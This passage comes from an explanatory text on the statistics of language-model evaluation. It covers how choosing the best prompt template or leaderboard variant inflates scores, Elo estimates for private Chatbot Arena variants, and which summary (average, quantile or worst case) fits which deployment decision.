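where the *Z*s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma_{\text{config}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's score between configurations. In the invented evaluation from earlier sections, the prompt and model × prompt effects both change a single model's score. Their variances add up to 0.0010, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

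| Templates tried | Expected maximum of standard normal draws | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.9 points |

Picking the best of five templates raises scores more for models that are more sensitive to the prompt, so a leaderboard is biased even if every developer does it.

The table assumes unlimited items. With 200 items and one run, the best of five templates would score about 4.4 points above average, but only 3.1 points of that would remain on new items. The rest is luck, which a developer can remove from the reported score by choosing the template on one set of items and testing it on another. The 3.1 points benefit a company that will use the chosen template, but they distort a comparison with models whose developers did not search for the best template.

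Choosing a template from noisy scores is also unreliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt often changes between evaluation conditions, especially when the budget is small. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence limit, which penalises prompts with a high average but little supporting data.

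Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch. Messing estimated the gain from this kind of selection. Arena ratings use the Elo scale, on which a model with a 56-point lead wins about 58% of matches. The table shows the expected gain from reporting the best of 27 variants. The first column of figures uses Messing's 4,676 matches, with a median of 163 per model, and the second projects the result to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard.

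| Scoring method | Gain in Messing's data | Projected gain with 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one prompt | 56 Elo | 41 Elo |
| Human votes | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| Average of 3 judges and 5 prompts | 32 Elo | 7 Elo |

Averaging over only the judges or only the prompts gave 46 Elo, about the same as human votes. The gain with one configuration stays large at 3,464 votes because adding votes does not reduce the noise from the judge and the prompt.

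These figures include only noise. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the best one's advantage would be genuine. The single-configuration estimate assumes that the developer can benefit from the choice of judge and prompt, which is harder on a leaderboard that fixes both for everyone.

### Which decisions need an average

The average is still a reasonable target for ordinary use when failures are rare. In the example with 20 configurations, a company that expects a million requests can expect about 3,450 harmful answers. This figure can be calculated from the average but not from any quantile. The average should weight each configuration by its share of traffic. If the bad configuration handled 1% of requests instead of 5%, the overall failure rate would be 0.15%.

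Some benchmarks report more than one summary. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, gives each model's average over several prompts and its maximum. The right choice depends on the decision:

| Question | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| Which model works better in typical use? | Average over configurations, weighted by use |
| Will the model work for customers who write their own prompts? | Low quantile of the scores, such as 5% |
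| How well can a team do after tuning its prompt? | Score of the chosen prompt on new items |
| How often will a severe failure occur? | Average failure rate, with rare-event sampling if needed |
| Can a determined user cause a severe failure? | Worst case, through a deliberate search |

A determined user chooses prompts deliberately, so neither an average nor a quantile over a random sample answers the last question. A search can, but Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss real ones by testing the wrong prompts. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety.

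The worst configuration found in a search needs a retest for the same reason that the best of *K* templates does. If an evaluator sends 100 requests to each of the 19 good configurations, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of them fails two or more times, giving it an observed failure rate of at least 2%. In a retest with 1,000 new requests per configuration, a good configuration would fail about once and the bad one about 50 times.
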